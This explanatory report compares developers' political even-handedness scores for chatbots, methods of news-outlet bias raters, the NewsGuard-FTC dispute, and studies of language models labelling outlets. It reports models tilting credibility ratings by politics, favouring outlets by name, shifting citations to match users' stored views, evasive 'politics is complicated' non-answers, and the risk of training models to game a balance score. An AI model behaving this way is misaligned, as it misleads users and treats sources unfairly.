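| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
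| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 included opposing perspectives 28% of the time, then corrected the figure eleven days later. A higher rate is not always better. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments in it, and adding the same sentence of doubt to the end of every essay would raise the rate without informing anybody.

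The models were tested under different conditions. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which includes instructions to be balanced, and Grok and Llama ran with their own system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores, and the Westwood study found that even a simple request for neutrality changes what readers perceive. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher with such a prompt, and Gemini's 97% is more impressive because it had none.

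### The scores in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about one percentage point of one another. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of the requests, the fewest of the three. Anthropic had made a small change to the grading that slightly altered the older models' scores, so scores from different reports are only roughly comparable.

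The most informative recent figures come from tests without a system prompt, because they show what training alone achieves. In Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. If the score is read as a share of the 1,350 pairs, the number that failed fell from about 69 to about 23. The gain came from political humour and requests to persuade the user, which have little to do with explaining why a senator voted no.

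OpenAI has published less. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the previous autumn's test but gives no new scores. The safety section of its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers subjects including disallowed content and mental health, but not political bias.

Opus 4.8's results show how much the choice of test matters. It scored in the mid-90s on paired prompts, about the same as Sonnet 4.6, yet 43% of its short answers in the Washington Post's test were exclusively left-leaning. Both results can hold because a model can argue each side equally well on request and still favour one when asked a question. A high score for even-handedness on paired prompts is therefore more reassuring about requests like "Write the strongest case that Vale voted for the drug makers" than about open questions like "Why did Vale vote no?", which resemble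 the Post's.

### Can developers grade themselves?

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own test questions, chose what to measure and graded the answers with one of their own models. Each also has a commercial interest in the result. Hall, who worked on the study of readers, argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that until better tools exist, technology executives will in effect decide which way the models lean.

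Anthropic mainly replies that outsiders can check its work using the prompts and grading instructions it has released. It also tried other graders. Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness agreed with those of Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The overall even-handedness scores that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the models had a correlation of 0.86.

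These figures make it unlikely that Claude's scores are simply favouritism by a Claude grader, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Most pairs pass, and two graders who pass nearly everything will usually agree. If each grader passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An agreement of 92% is well above that, though a good deal closer to it than to 50%.

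Graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. If graders share this tendency, replacing one with another will not reveal it. Human graders disagree more, but some of their disagreement may reflect real differences over what is fair, and a consistent model grader would hide those differences.

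Outside tests are the better remedy. In April Anthropic said it was working with three organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression. Independent results can look much worse than the developers' own. Forum AI found that chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government. But that figure combines three kinds of failure, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem was political.

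### Equally poor answers

Two answers can be balanced but useless, as when a model responds to every question about a politician's motives, regardless of party, with "politics is complicated." Anthropic tries to exclude this by requiring in its instructions that both answers be helpful, and its separate measure of refusals detects models that decline outright.

Whether that works depends on the grader. As a check, described in an appendix, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. In others, one side got a clearly more persuasive answer. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, so its low score of 66% depends partly on Claude's stricter grading.

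Even a strict grader would miss faults that both answers share, such as an overly charitable reading of motives, so someone still has to check the answers against the evidence.

### When the truth is lopsided

The evidence on a political question sometimes favours one side. Suppose a test uses two prompts, one requesting research that supports a claim and the other requesting research that supports its opposite. If nearly all the research supports the claim, an honest model will give a stronger answer to the first prompt. A grader that looks for similar strength of evidence may mark this down as bias. A developer that trained its models to raise such a score could teach them to exaggerate the weaker case.

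Anthropic could reply that it also wants Claude to be accurate, and that many of the test's tasks, such as writing essays and funny stories, involve presenting a point of view rather than finding the truth. That is a fair defence for essay writing, but a weaker one for tasks that involve evaluating evidence, where a difference between the two answers may be correct.

To test how models answer questions about motives, testers can keep the facts of Vale's case and change only the senator's name and party, so that nothing in the record justifies a different answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used this approach for international conflicts, giving models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. The other models did so in at most 2.8% of pairs.

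Loaded questions about senators could produce the same inconsistency. A model might say there is no evidence that a Democratic senator sold out, then explain why a Republican with an identical record did. Each answer could look reasonable to the user who received it, and only comparing the two would reveal the slant.

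## How are news outlets rated for partisan lean?

A user who has read about the donations to Senator Vale may next ask whether the paper that reported them leans left or right. Unlike a politician's motive, an outlet's lean is easy to look up, because several organisations publish ratings of thousands of outlets. These ratings are still judgements, and the organisations use quite different methods to reach them.

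### Averaging opinions across the spectrum

AllSides, an American company, sorts outlets into Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right. It also scores them from −6 (furthest left) to +6 (furthest right). Scores within one point of zero count as Center, and scores of 3 or more in either direction count as Left or Right. The ratings don't measure reliability.

One of AllSides' main methods is a blind survey. Ordinary Americans who have rated their own politics read an outlet's headlines and articles without its name or branding, then rate how biased they are. AllSides averages the ratings within each political group and then across the groups, so a group doesn't count for more because it has more respondents. In AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025), 420 people rated MS NOW, the cable channel formerly called MSNBC, at −5.08. Hiding the name stops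 people from rating an outlet's reputation instead of its articles, but they see only a small sample of its work from a short period, without photographs.

The other main method is an editorial review by six to nine trained panellists, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. Each panellist studies the outlet alone, discusses it with the others, and then gives it a number. AllSides averages the numbers within each group and then averages the three results. Suppose the two left-wing panellists say −1, the two centrists say −2, and the two right-wing panellists say −4 and −5. The group averages are −1, −2 and −4.5, so the outlet gets −2.5, or Lean Left, although both right-wing panellists would call it Left. The panel can replace the calculated number only if everyone present agrees.

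AllSides deliberately avoids a scoring rubric. In its example, a story has a neutral photograph, which scores 0 for bias, and a wildly slanted headline, which scores 8. The average of 4 suggests moderate bias, though most people would think the headline outweighs the photograph. But without a rubric, an outsider can't retrace how a panellist arrived at a rating such as −4.

AllSides also states how confident it is in each rating, with higher confidence when several methods agree. Visitors to its site can vote on a rating, and their votes can prompt a new review. The votes do not change the rating directly, because visitors know which outlet they are judging and may come mostly from one political side.

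In February AllSides (2026) introduced a faster review, in which six panellists separately rate 15 headlines and seven articles chosen at random. The first outlet reviewed this way was The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative opponents of Donald Trump, and AllSides moved it from Lean Right to Left (−3.57). One reviewer objected that an article was mindreading when it said that Trump "loves being sucked up to". Reviewers can therefore treat an unsupported claim about a politician's motives as evidence of the outlet's lean.

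### Scoring articles one at a time

Ad Fontes Media rates outlets by scoring their individual articles and broadcasts, according to its *Methodology*. Three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, score an article separately, then discuss any differences in their scores over a video call. If large differences remain, a second balanced panel scores the article again. The company has rated more than 94,600 articles and programmes from about 4,770 sources.

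Each article gets a bias score and a reliability score. The bias score runs from −42 to +42 and depends on the article's political position, its language, and how it compares with other coverage of the same subject. The reliability score runs from 0 to 64 and depends mainly on whether the article is true, how much it relies on fact rather than opinion, and whether its headline and graphics are fair. Reliability scores above 36 are generally good, and those below 24 generally indicate problems.

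Ad Fontes Media gives highly biased and low-quality articles more weight when it calculates an outlet's overall score. This is defensible, since sober reports don't cancel out the propaganda a reader sees alongside them, but Ad Fontes keeps the exact weights secret. Its *Newsmax Website Bias and Reliability* gives the conservative site Newsmax an overall bias score of 13.38, or "Strong Right", while the 25 recent samples on the same page average only about 6.3. The samples range from several news reports at or near zero to a column on Trump and the economy at 20.67. The weights probably explain part of the gap and older articles may explain the rest, but outsiders can't check.

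An outlet's rating also depends on which articles are sampled. Ad Fontes samples the ones a site displays most prominently. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) found in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* that the more engaging articles in The New York Times also tended to be more politically polarizing. If editors put engaging articles at the top of the page, a sample taken from there could make an outlet look more partisan than its full output is, though the sample may also be closer to what people read.

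### A formula with fixed weights

Unlike AllSides, Media Bias Fact Check uses a detailed rubric. Media Bias Fact Check's *Methodology* requires reviewers to examine at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet. Staff, contractors and volunteers may contribute research, but one primary editor has the final say, so disagreements end with that person's decision. An outlet gets four scores from −10 (left) to +10 (right), which go into a formula:

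bias = 0.35 × economic position + 0.35 × social position + 0.15 × balance of news reports + 0.15 × editorial bias

In the organisation's own example, an outlet scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social issues, −5 on news balance and 0 on editorials:

0.35 × (−2.5) + 0.35 × (−7.5) + 0.15 × (−5) + 0.15 × 0 = −4.25

That makes it "Left-Center", a band that runs from −2 to −4.9.

Under these weights, 70% of the score depends on the policies an outlet favours and only 15% on whether its news reports are balanced. In principle, an outlet whose news reports were as left-wing as the scale allows would get −1.5 and the label "Least Biased" if it scored zero on everything else. In practice, such an outlet would be very unlikely to score zero on economics and social issues.

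Media Bias Fact Check scores factual reporting separately from lean, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Failed fact checks make up 40% of that score, sourcing and transparency 25% each, and one-sidedness 10%. It then combines lean and accuracy in a third rating, for credibility, which gives an outlet extra points for being near the centre. As a result, two fairly new outlets with medium traffic and the same "High" rating for factual reporting can differ in credibility. A "Least Biased" outlet gets seven points, which means high credibility, while a "Left" or "Right" outlet gets five, which means medium credibility.

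### Rating reliability without lean

NewsGuard rates outlets on nine pass-or-fail criteria, not on a left-right scale. Under its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, NewsGuard's journalists award a site up to 100 points. Not publishing a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content is worth 22 points, the most of any criterion, and gathering and presenting information responsibly is worth 18. The other criteria cover corrections, headlines, the separation of news from opinion, and openness about owners, advertising, editors and authors. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. A site that fails the criterion on false content will often fail the one on responsible reporting too and lose 40 points, so one more failure would put it below 60.

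Several analysts and senior editors review each NewsGuard rating, according to its *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report*. If a site seems to fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment before publishing the rating and includes any relevant reply. It gives no partial credit, which it admits can make the scores less precise.

A strongly partisan site can still score 100 if it is accurate and open about its point of view. It could lose 12.5 points if it hid that view while choosing stories that plainly served one side.

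### Measuring lean from citations, phrases and readers

Researchers have tried to replace a panel's impressions with things they can count. In a 2005 study, the political scientist Tim Groseclose and the economist Jeffrey Milyo counted how often members of Congress and news outlets cited various think tanks and policy groups. They already had a score for each legislator, based on ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that grades votes from 0 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). They assumed that the probability of a legislator with score x citing group j was:

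P(j) = exp(aⱼ + bⱼx) ÷ sum of exp(aₖ + bₖx) over all groups k

Here a reflects how often people cite a group overall, and b reflects how much more liberals cite it than conservatives do. For a news outlet, x is unknown, so the researchers looked for the value that best fitted its citations. Suppose there are only two groups, one conservative and one liberal. Legislators who score 20 cite the conservative group 80% of the time, and those who score 80 cite it 20% of the time. A newspaper that cites both groups equally often would score 50.

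All but two of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the average member of Congress, and the news pages of The Wall Street Journal scored furthest left. But the scores depend on which groups an outlet cites, and a reporter may cite a group for its expertise rather than its politics. The method also placed the American Civil Liberties Union near the centre, partly because conservatives in Congress had quoted its objections to a campaign finance bill.

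The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used language instead. For a 2010 study, they picked 1,000 phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. For each phrase they fitted a straight line, frequency = a + by, where y is the share of the vote that George W. Bush won in a legislator's constituency in 2004. They then estimated a newspaper's y from how often it used each phrase (f):

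y = sum of b(f − a) ÷ sum of b²

In an invented example with two phrases, "death tax" has a = 1 and b = 4, and "estate tax" has a = 5 and b = −2. A newspaper uses the first 3.4 times per thousand phrases and the second 4.2 times. Its score is (4 × 2.4 + (−2) × (−0.8)) ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.56, so its use of the two phrases is most like that of a legislator from a place where Bush won 56% of the vote. "Death tax" alone would give 0.60, and "estate tax" alone would give 0.40. The combined score is closer to 0.60 because the use of "death tax" varies more with Bush's vote share. Rozado's test of the vocabulary of language models, described earlier, uses a similar idea.

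Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that a newspaper's language followed the politics of its potential readers, while the identity of its owner explained far less. That might tempt someone to measure lean from the audience alone, and some researchers do. Ronald Robertson and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to American voter records in 2018 and scored websites by who shared them:

audience score = (R − D) ÷ (R + D)

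R is the share of Republican accounts that posted links to a site, and D is the share of Democratic accounts that did. The score runs from −1 (only Democratic accounts linked to it) to +1 (only Republican accounts did).

Suppose the Harbour Ledger, an invented paper, broke the story of Vale's donations. It is the only daily in a heavily Democratic city. If 4% of Democratic accounts and 1% of Republican accounts share its articles, its audience score is (1 − 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = −0.6, which is well to the left. Its audience leans left because of where its readers live, but a balanced panel finds no slant in its articles, most of which are about schools, ferries and the council budget. Vale's supporters could truthfully say that Democrats read the Ledger, but this would not show that the paper slanted its report. AllSides and Ad Fontes base their ratings on content for this sort of reason, and an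 expert quoted by Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, doubted that it made sense to rate local news for bias at all.

In a 2016 study, Ceren Budak, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao measured content directly, using online readers instead of a trained panel. They used software to find political articles from 15 outlets, then paid 749 people to rate more than 10,000 of them. The readers rated each article as positive, neutral or negative toward Democrats, and separately toward Republicans. The researchers combined the two ratings, so that criticism of Democrats counted the same as praise of Republicans. Most articles were neutral, and the major outlets differed less than their reputations suggested. The outlets showed their slant more by criticising the side they disliked than by praising the one they favoured. The method can miss slant in the choice of stories, since an outlet could report every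 scandal in one party in neutral language and ignore the other party's scandals.

### How far the ratings agree

*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024) compared AllSides and Ad Fontes ratings of news sources for an experiment on chatbots. The correlation was 0.8, so one set of ratings accounts for about 65% of the variation in the other. This is substantial agreement, though some of it comes from easy cases, such as distinguishing a socialist magazine from a Trump-supporting website. The raters are also not fully independent, since AllSides sometimes considers other organisations' analyses.

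Three outlets were on opposite sides. The data had Newsmax, The Daily Signal and Mic to the right of centre according to AllSides, but to the left according to Ad Fontes. For Newsmax this would be an astonishing disagreement, but the raters' own pages show nothing like it:

| Rater | Lean of Newsmax | Reliability of Newsmax |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides, 2022 survey | Right | not rated |
| Ad Fontes Media | Strong Right | 28.34 out of 64 |
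| Media Bias Fact Check, earlier review | Right | Low |
| Huitsing and Van Zandt (2017), in *Newsmax*, updated October 2026 | Right | Mixed |

The last row is Media Bias Fact Check's current review. Ad Fontes Media's *The Daily Signal Bias and Reliability* rates the site +17.08, or "Strong Right".

The most likely explanation is an error in the data. Peterson took the ratings from copies that other people had posted online, not directly from the raters, and the Ad Fontes copy dated from 2019. A lost minus sign or a shifted row could move an outlet to the wrong side. For Mic, the error is probably in the AllSides figure instead, because Mic was a progressive site for young readers. Ad Fontes could in theory have changed its ratings of Newsmax and The Daily Signal since 2019, and only its original scores from that year would show which explanation is right. If the three placements are errors,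 the two raters probably agree more closely than the correlation of 0.8 suggests.

Media Bias Fact Check's *Ad Fontes Media* likewise finds that Ad Fontes's placements roughly match Media Bias Fact Check's own. The raters agree well on which side of the centre an outlet belongs. There is less reason to trust their fine distinctions, such as whether an outlet is Center or Lean Left, which AllSides says its own panels sometimes struggle to decide.

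### Lean and reliability

In Peterson's data, outlets far from the centre in either direction had much lower reliability scores. Reliability correlated at −0.79 with the square of an outlet's lean, which measures distance from the centre regardless of side. This may be because outlets with extreme views have to distort the facts more often. But the same Ad Fontes analysts score an article's lean and its reliability, so an analyst irritated by its politics might also mark down its reliability.

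The correlation weakens to −0.58 when the measure of lean comes from AllSides, which uses different raters, instead of Ad Fontes. This fits the suspicion that some of the correlation comes from analysts judging both at once. But the AllSides ratings in these data have only five levels, and a coarser scale could also weaken the correlation.

Even if ratings for partisan lean and factual reporting were strongly correlated, an outlet's rating on one would not determine its rating on the other. Media Bias Fact Check raised Newsmax's rating for factual reporting from "Low" to "Mixed" but kept the outlet on the right. In their review, Huitsing and Van Zandt describe the site's straight news reporting as generally reliable, but fault the site for repeated failures of verification and one-sided political coverage.

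### Where the centre lies

A left-right scale needs a centre, and rating methods define it differently. AllSides uses the average judgement of Americans, while Groseclose and Milyo used the average position in American politics. An outlet's rating therefore depends on the country used as the reference, as in the Swedish test of chatbots. On Media Bias Fact Check's scale, a newspaper that scored −5 on economics, for supporting social democracy, and −5 on social issues would get −3.5 overall and the label "Left-Center", even if its news and editorials were perfectly balanced. In Sweden, the same newspaper might be near the middle. Media Bias Fact Check acknowledges that its scale mainly suits the United States and warns readers to take care when comparing sources from other countries.

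The centre also moves over time. The Bulwark may have moved left before AllSides changed its rating, or opposition to Trump may have stopped counting as right-wing. A panel can't easily tell which happened, because it judges an outlet against the politics of its day. AllSides says only that the new rating describes the content it reviewed in December 2025. A label is therefore incomplete without a date and a country.

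### One label for a whole newsroom

Many newspapers have an opinion section that is much more partisan than their news reports. A single rating for both could mislead someone deciding whether to trust a newsroom report on Vale's donations. AllSides often rates the opinion pages separately if they differ significantly from the news, and the editorial board's views make up roughly 60% of that rating. AllSides ratings normally cover only written material online, so a rating for NPR does not describe NPR's radio programmes.

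Ad Fontes Media labels opinion articles as opinion but includes them in an outlet's overall score. It also rates individual programmes. Its *Saturday Agenda Bias and Reliability* gives that Newsmax show a bias score of 22.58, far to the right of Newsmax's website.

An outlet's label may also be wrong for a particular article, so judging whether one report is slanted still requires reading it. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) cites an earlier finding that only 3.11% of individually labeled articles differed from their outlet's general lean. That seems low given that Ad Fontes scored many of the Newsmax samples near zero. But the two figures measure different things, and people who label an article may be influenced by knowing who published it.

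### Are the raters biased?

Conservatives have accused several raters of favouring the left. In The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit*, the conservative campaigner Brent Bozell called the Ad Fontes ranking system "a lie". The article compared the reliability scores of The Washington Post (38.37), Fox News (36.22) and The Daily Wire itself (32.79). According to InfluenceWatch, critics on the right say NewsGuard favours traditional newspapers and is biased against conservative outlets, which NewsGuard denies.

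The Daily Wire's accusation could be true even though the outlet has an obvious interest in the matter. Reliability scores in Peterson's data also tended to be lower for outlets further to the right. Conservative outlets may have been less accurate on average, or the analysts may have judged them more harshly, and the scores alone can't show which. Counting failed fact checks would help only partly, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine.

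Ad Fontes Media's *Is the Media Bias Chart…Biased?* concludes that the chart is biased because all people are, but argues that biased people can still produce something useful. Vanessa Otero, the company's founder, made the first chart alone in 2016. In an account published by Poynter, she agrees with readers who told her that the chart was biased because she was, and says this is why she uses mixed panels.

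Mixed panels are a good answer to the charge that one side controls the ratings, but they offer less protection against assumptions that all the panellists share. AllSides concedes that a panel may have a moderate Democrat but no progressive, or a traditional conservative but no libertarian. It has also had its own site rated in a blind survey, in which 458 people placed it at −0.42, or Center. This shows that AllSides looks balanced to Americans on average, not that its rating of any particular outlet is right. Media Bias Fact Check has no balanced panel and guards against bias mainly by publishing its scoring rules and its reasons.

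### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The dispute over NewsGuard has reached the courts. Advertisers use its ratings to decide where to place ads, so a low score can cost a site money. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded information from NewsGuard while investigating whether advertisers had illegally boycotted conservative websites. NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026) reports the company's claim that the investigation was retaliation for protected speech. The FTC replied that this was an antitrust investigation and that NewsGuard could not show retaliation, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026).

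Saying that the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard is a claim about motive. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) states that motive as fact in its headline. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Extends Ad Boycott Probe a Judge Said Violates Free Speech* (2026), a federal judge ruled in 2025 that the same investigation was retaliation against an advocacy group. That ruling makes a similar motive toward NewsGuard more plausible but does not prove it.

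In March the FTC refused to cancel its demand, but later withdrew it after a settlement. NewsGuard argued in court that the settlement made matters worse because the FTC had used it, along with an earlier condition on a merger, to stop advertising agencies from buying NewsGuard's ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the agency. NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm. The company was free to ask again, but it appealed at once.

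By early October 2026, the case had reached the federal appeals court in Washington, where a panel questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about how the FTC's actions had harmed the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The case is about what the FTC did and why, so NewsGuard could win without any court deciding whether it rates conservative sites fairly.

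## How well do language models classify news outlets, and how should they answer?

AllSides and Ad Fontes Media need several people to rate an outlet, while a chatbot can label one in seconds. Researchers have checked chatbots' labels mainly by comparing them with human ratings. Models usually agree with human raters about which way a well-known outlet leans. They do less well at judging reliability, single articles and obscure outlets.

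### Labels from a web address

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 outlets, without internet access. The model could place each outlet on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, or return −1 if it could not classify the outlet. It labelled only 1,975, about a third. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.89 with those of Media Bias Fact Check, which means the two put the outlets in nearly the same order. GPT-4's labels were on average 0.08 points further left.

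The figure of 0.89 overstates how well GPT-4 did. The model tended to skip outlets that Media Bias Fact Check considers centrist, which left a larger share of easy cases. It was also much better at telling left from right than at making finer distinctions. Among outlets that Media Bias Fact Check placed on the left or far left, the correlation was only 0.12. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

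*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) tested three models on 27 American and 20 German outlets. It asked about political lean and credibility in separate prompts so that one answer could not influence the other. For the American outlets, the models' ratings correlated with Media Bias Fact Check's at 0.83 to 0.85 on lean and 0.80 to 0.84 on factual reporting.

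The models' ratings of outlets' political lean also correlated with those of the American public in surveys, at 0.67 to 0.76 across Democrats, Independents and Republicans. On credibility, the correlations were 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats and between −0.24 and −0.01 with Republicans. Media Bias Fact Check's ratings showed a similar split, so the models may be closer to Democrats because they follow the experts. These correlations don't show whether the experts are right. A chatbot that calls an outlet right-wing will probably surprise few people in either party, but many Republicans may see it as partisan if it calls the outlet unreliable.

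### Who gets called unreliable

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, later updated with models from 2024) asked nine models to rate the credibility of 7,523 websites from 0 to 1, given only their web addresses. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.50 with a combined set of human expert ratings. The models probably learned from many of the same web pages, so they can share mistakes, and checking one chatbot's answer against another's gives a user less assurance than it seems to.

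Yang and Menczer measured political tilt by subtracting the experts' rating of each site from the model's. Suppose a model rates two sites 0.7, while experts rate the left-leaning one 0.6 and the right-leaning one 0.8. The model has overrated the left-leaning site by 0.1 and underrated the other by the same amount. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites on average. When the researchers told the models to identify as Republicans, the tilt reversed.

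In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), six models read the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets and classified each outlet as reliable or unreliable. They caught between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. Those rates alone don't show how well the models classify outlets, because a model that called every outlet unreliable would catch them all. Llama 4 Maverick misclassified 35% of the reliable outlets and GPT-4o mini 32%, considerably more than the other four models.

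The models were more likely to make this mistake about right-leaning outlets than about centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers repeatedly sampled 40 outlets for each combination of lean and reliability, so the difference was not simply because the right had more unreliable outlets. They suggest the models learned from text in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together. A model could learn a pattern that is accurate on average and still be unfair to a conservative newspaper that checks its facts.

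Conservative critics say NewsGuard rates conservative outlets too harshly. If they are right, the conservative outlets it rated reliable met a stricter standard, and the models treated those outlets even more unfairly than the results suggest.

Loru and colleagues also used Media Bias Fact Check's credibility ratings as a benchmark. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) points out that these ratings depend partly on an outlet's political lean. A model that marked outlets down just for being partisan would therefore match the ratings more closely. The problem is smaller for the factual-reporting ratings that Neves and colleagues used.

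### Judging the article instead of the outlet

In *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), nine models classified 12,000 political news articles from their titles and text. A third of the articles had each of the AllSides labels Left, Center and Right, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48.0%, and GPT-5 scored 47.5%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa shows how far a score is above chance:

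κ = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.480 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.22

Claude therefore got about 22% of the way from guesswork to complete agreement with AllSides.

The commercial models called too many articles centrist. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models favour cautious, centrist language. The answer format may also have contributed, because the models had to choose one of three labels and could not say they were unsure, which made "Center" a natural label for doubtful cases. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency in the earlier test, where it could leave an outlet unrated.

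"Center" may also sometimes have been a better description of an article than its label. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the articles came from a collection in which almost every article has the same label as its outlet. A dry report on a budget vote could easily be labeled "Left" because it came from a left-wing outlet. Someone with a list of outlet ratings could get nearly all the labels right without reading the articles.

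When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same collection without telling it where each article came from, it matched 62% of the labels. It scored higher than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but the two studies used different prompts and samples, so neither percentage is a fixed measure of a model's ability. Adding a list of outlets and their usual leanings to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 68%. On short snippets from a newer collection, its score fell to about 42%.

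### Memory, name or text

A model could label an outlet in at least three ways. It may repeat a published rating from its training data, infer the outlet's political lean from its name, or judge the articles it is given. All three can give the same answer for a famous outlet, but a remembered rating can be out of date, a name can mislead, and a few articles may not be typical of the outlet.

Some evidence suggests that models rely on information from their training. Loru and colleagues repeated their reliability test with only the web addresses. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most of the target cases and raises few false alarms. Removing the homepage lowered the scores fairly little, from 0.86 to 0.78 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini.

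In the study by Neves and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b mentioned AllSides or Media Bias Fact Check in 1.8% of its explanations. The model had therefore learned about these raters, but it was not necessarily copying their ratings.

Names can also mislead models. Yang and Menczer found that five of their nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org.

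Swapping the outlets' names on articles is the best way to separate the influence of the name from that of the text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on news stories about 3,855 events. For each event, the models chose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most of the larger models preferred articles labelled with the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, even when the text came from a right-leaning one. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

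That experiment measured which article a model preferred, not how it labelled an outlet's lean. A similar design could test the labels:

| What the model sees | If it repeats published ratings | If it infers lean from the name | If it judges the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known outlet's neutral name, without articles | Gives the published label | Has no basis for a label | Has no basis for a label |
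| An invented name such as "The Patriot Standard", without articles | Has no basis for a label | Says right | Has no basis for a label |
| Left-wing articles without a name | Has no basis for a label | Has no basis for a label | Says left |
| Left-wing articles under the name of a well-known right-wing outlet | Says right | Says right if the name suggests it | Says left |

The articles should be newer than the model's training data, or the model might recognise them. The researchers would also have to remove phrases that could identify the outlet, such as "told this newspaper's Washington bureau".

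A model may well combine all three methods, in which case the experiment would show how much each one matters. If swapping the names moved a label by 1.5 points on average, and swapping the articles moved it by 0.5, the name would have three times as much influence as the text.

The Bulwark's rating can help test whether a model relies on memorised labels. AllSides moved the outlet from Lean Right to Left in February 2026, so a model that had memorised the older rating would still call it Lean Right. A user given only that label could not tell that it was out of date.

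### What web search changes

With web search, a model can look up an outlet's current rating instead of relying on memory. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study of homepages, Gemini and GPT models could open web pages and search the web while assessing 71 outlets, but were told not to look up human ratings. That rule suits an experiment on the models' own judgment but would be a poor one for a chatbot, because a rating with a date and a named source is often the most useful thing it can find.

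The models searched the web for only 20% to 23% of the outlets. The prompt presented search largely as a fallback, so the models might search more often under other instructions.

A model that searches must also choose among sources, and its choices can be slanted. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, published in November 2026, tested six recent models and found that the first three sources each model cited leaned left on average. The lean was smallest for Claude Fable 5.1 (−0.10) and largest for GPT-6.1 Sol (−0.36).

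Information stored about the user also changed which sources the models cited. When a model's memory recorded that the user liked a particular right-leaning outlet, that outlet appeared among the first three citations 39 percentage points more often. Models were 6.3 points more likely to cite an article containing misinformation when their memory recorded that the user distrusted the media.

Neither study measured whether search makes labels for outlets more accurate. The results for memory suggest a simple test of whether a chatbot labels an outlet the same way for accounts with different political views stored in memory. A chatbot may reasonably recommend different reading to different people, but Newsmax's political lean is the same for every user.

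### An answer about Newsmax

Suppose a user asks, "Is Newsmax left or right?" Using the ratings from the previous section, a chatbot could reply:
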